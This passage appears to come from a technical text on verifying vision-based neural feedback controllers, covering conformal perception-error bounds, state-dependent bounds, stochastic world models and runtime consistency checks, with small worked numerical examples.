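A 1% risk per image is too high for a controller that acts repeatedly. If the developer adds up the risks of each step, a 99% guarantee that the error bound holds throughout a 100-step run requires limiting the risk to 0.01% per step, which takes at least 9,999 test images. With exactly 9,999 images, the bound is the largest error among them. This method can't cover a run of unlimited length, because any fixed risk per step eventually adds up to 100%.

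The developer could instead record 999 complete runs and find the largest error in each. The 990th smallest of these errors then bounds every error in a new run with 99% probability, but only if the new run has the same length, the same controller and similar conditions. Fog or a scratched lens can invalidate either kind of bound. A new controller can too, because it may steer the agent to places where the camera images are different.

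A single bound for all states can also be unnecessarily large. Suppose the error can reach 1.5 when |x| ≤ 1 but only 0.3 elsewhere. If the bound is 1.5 everywhere, the next state could be as large as 2.05, and the proof fails. With separate bounds, the next state is at most 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25 from the inner region and 1.6 + 0.09 = 1.69 from elsewhere, so the proof succeeds. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds* develops this idea. Using more regions makes each bound tighter but weakens the overall guarantee, since any of the bounds could fail. In a case study of the car that must rock its way out of a valley, the method predicted a significantly smaller range of possible states than earlier methods, which set a bound for each time step.

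Another option is to replace the camera with a learned model, as in the aircraft taxiing benchmark. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a way to verify whole runs. The learned model takes the state and random numbers representing variation in the scene, and produces what the controller would observe. The verifier divides the starting states into cells and simulates many runs from each to look for failures. It also computes guaranteed bounds on the observations, the controller's actions and the next states. As with the taxiing proof, the developer still needs measurements to show that the learned model's observations match the real camera's.

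These methods have been developed on small simulated tasks, and a developer who uses them on a real machine should expect the perception bound to fail occasionally. The agent can detect some failures by comparing successive estimates. In the one-variable system, suppose the bound is 0.3 and the current estimate is 1.0. The true state is then between 0.7 and 1.3. The program applies u = −3, so the next state must be between 0.47 and 1.13, and the next estimate should be between 0.17 and 1.43. If that estimate is 1.8, either the bound or the environment model is wrong, and the agent can switch to a backup that doesn't use the camera. An error that grows slowly could still pass this check.
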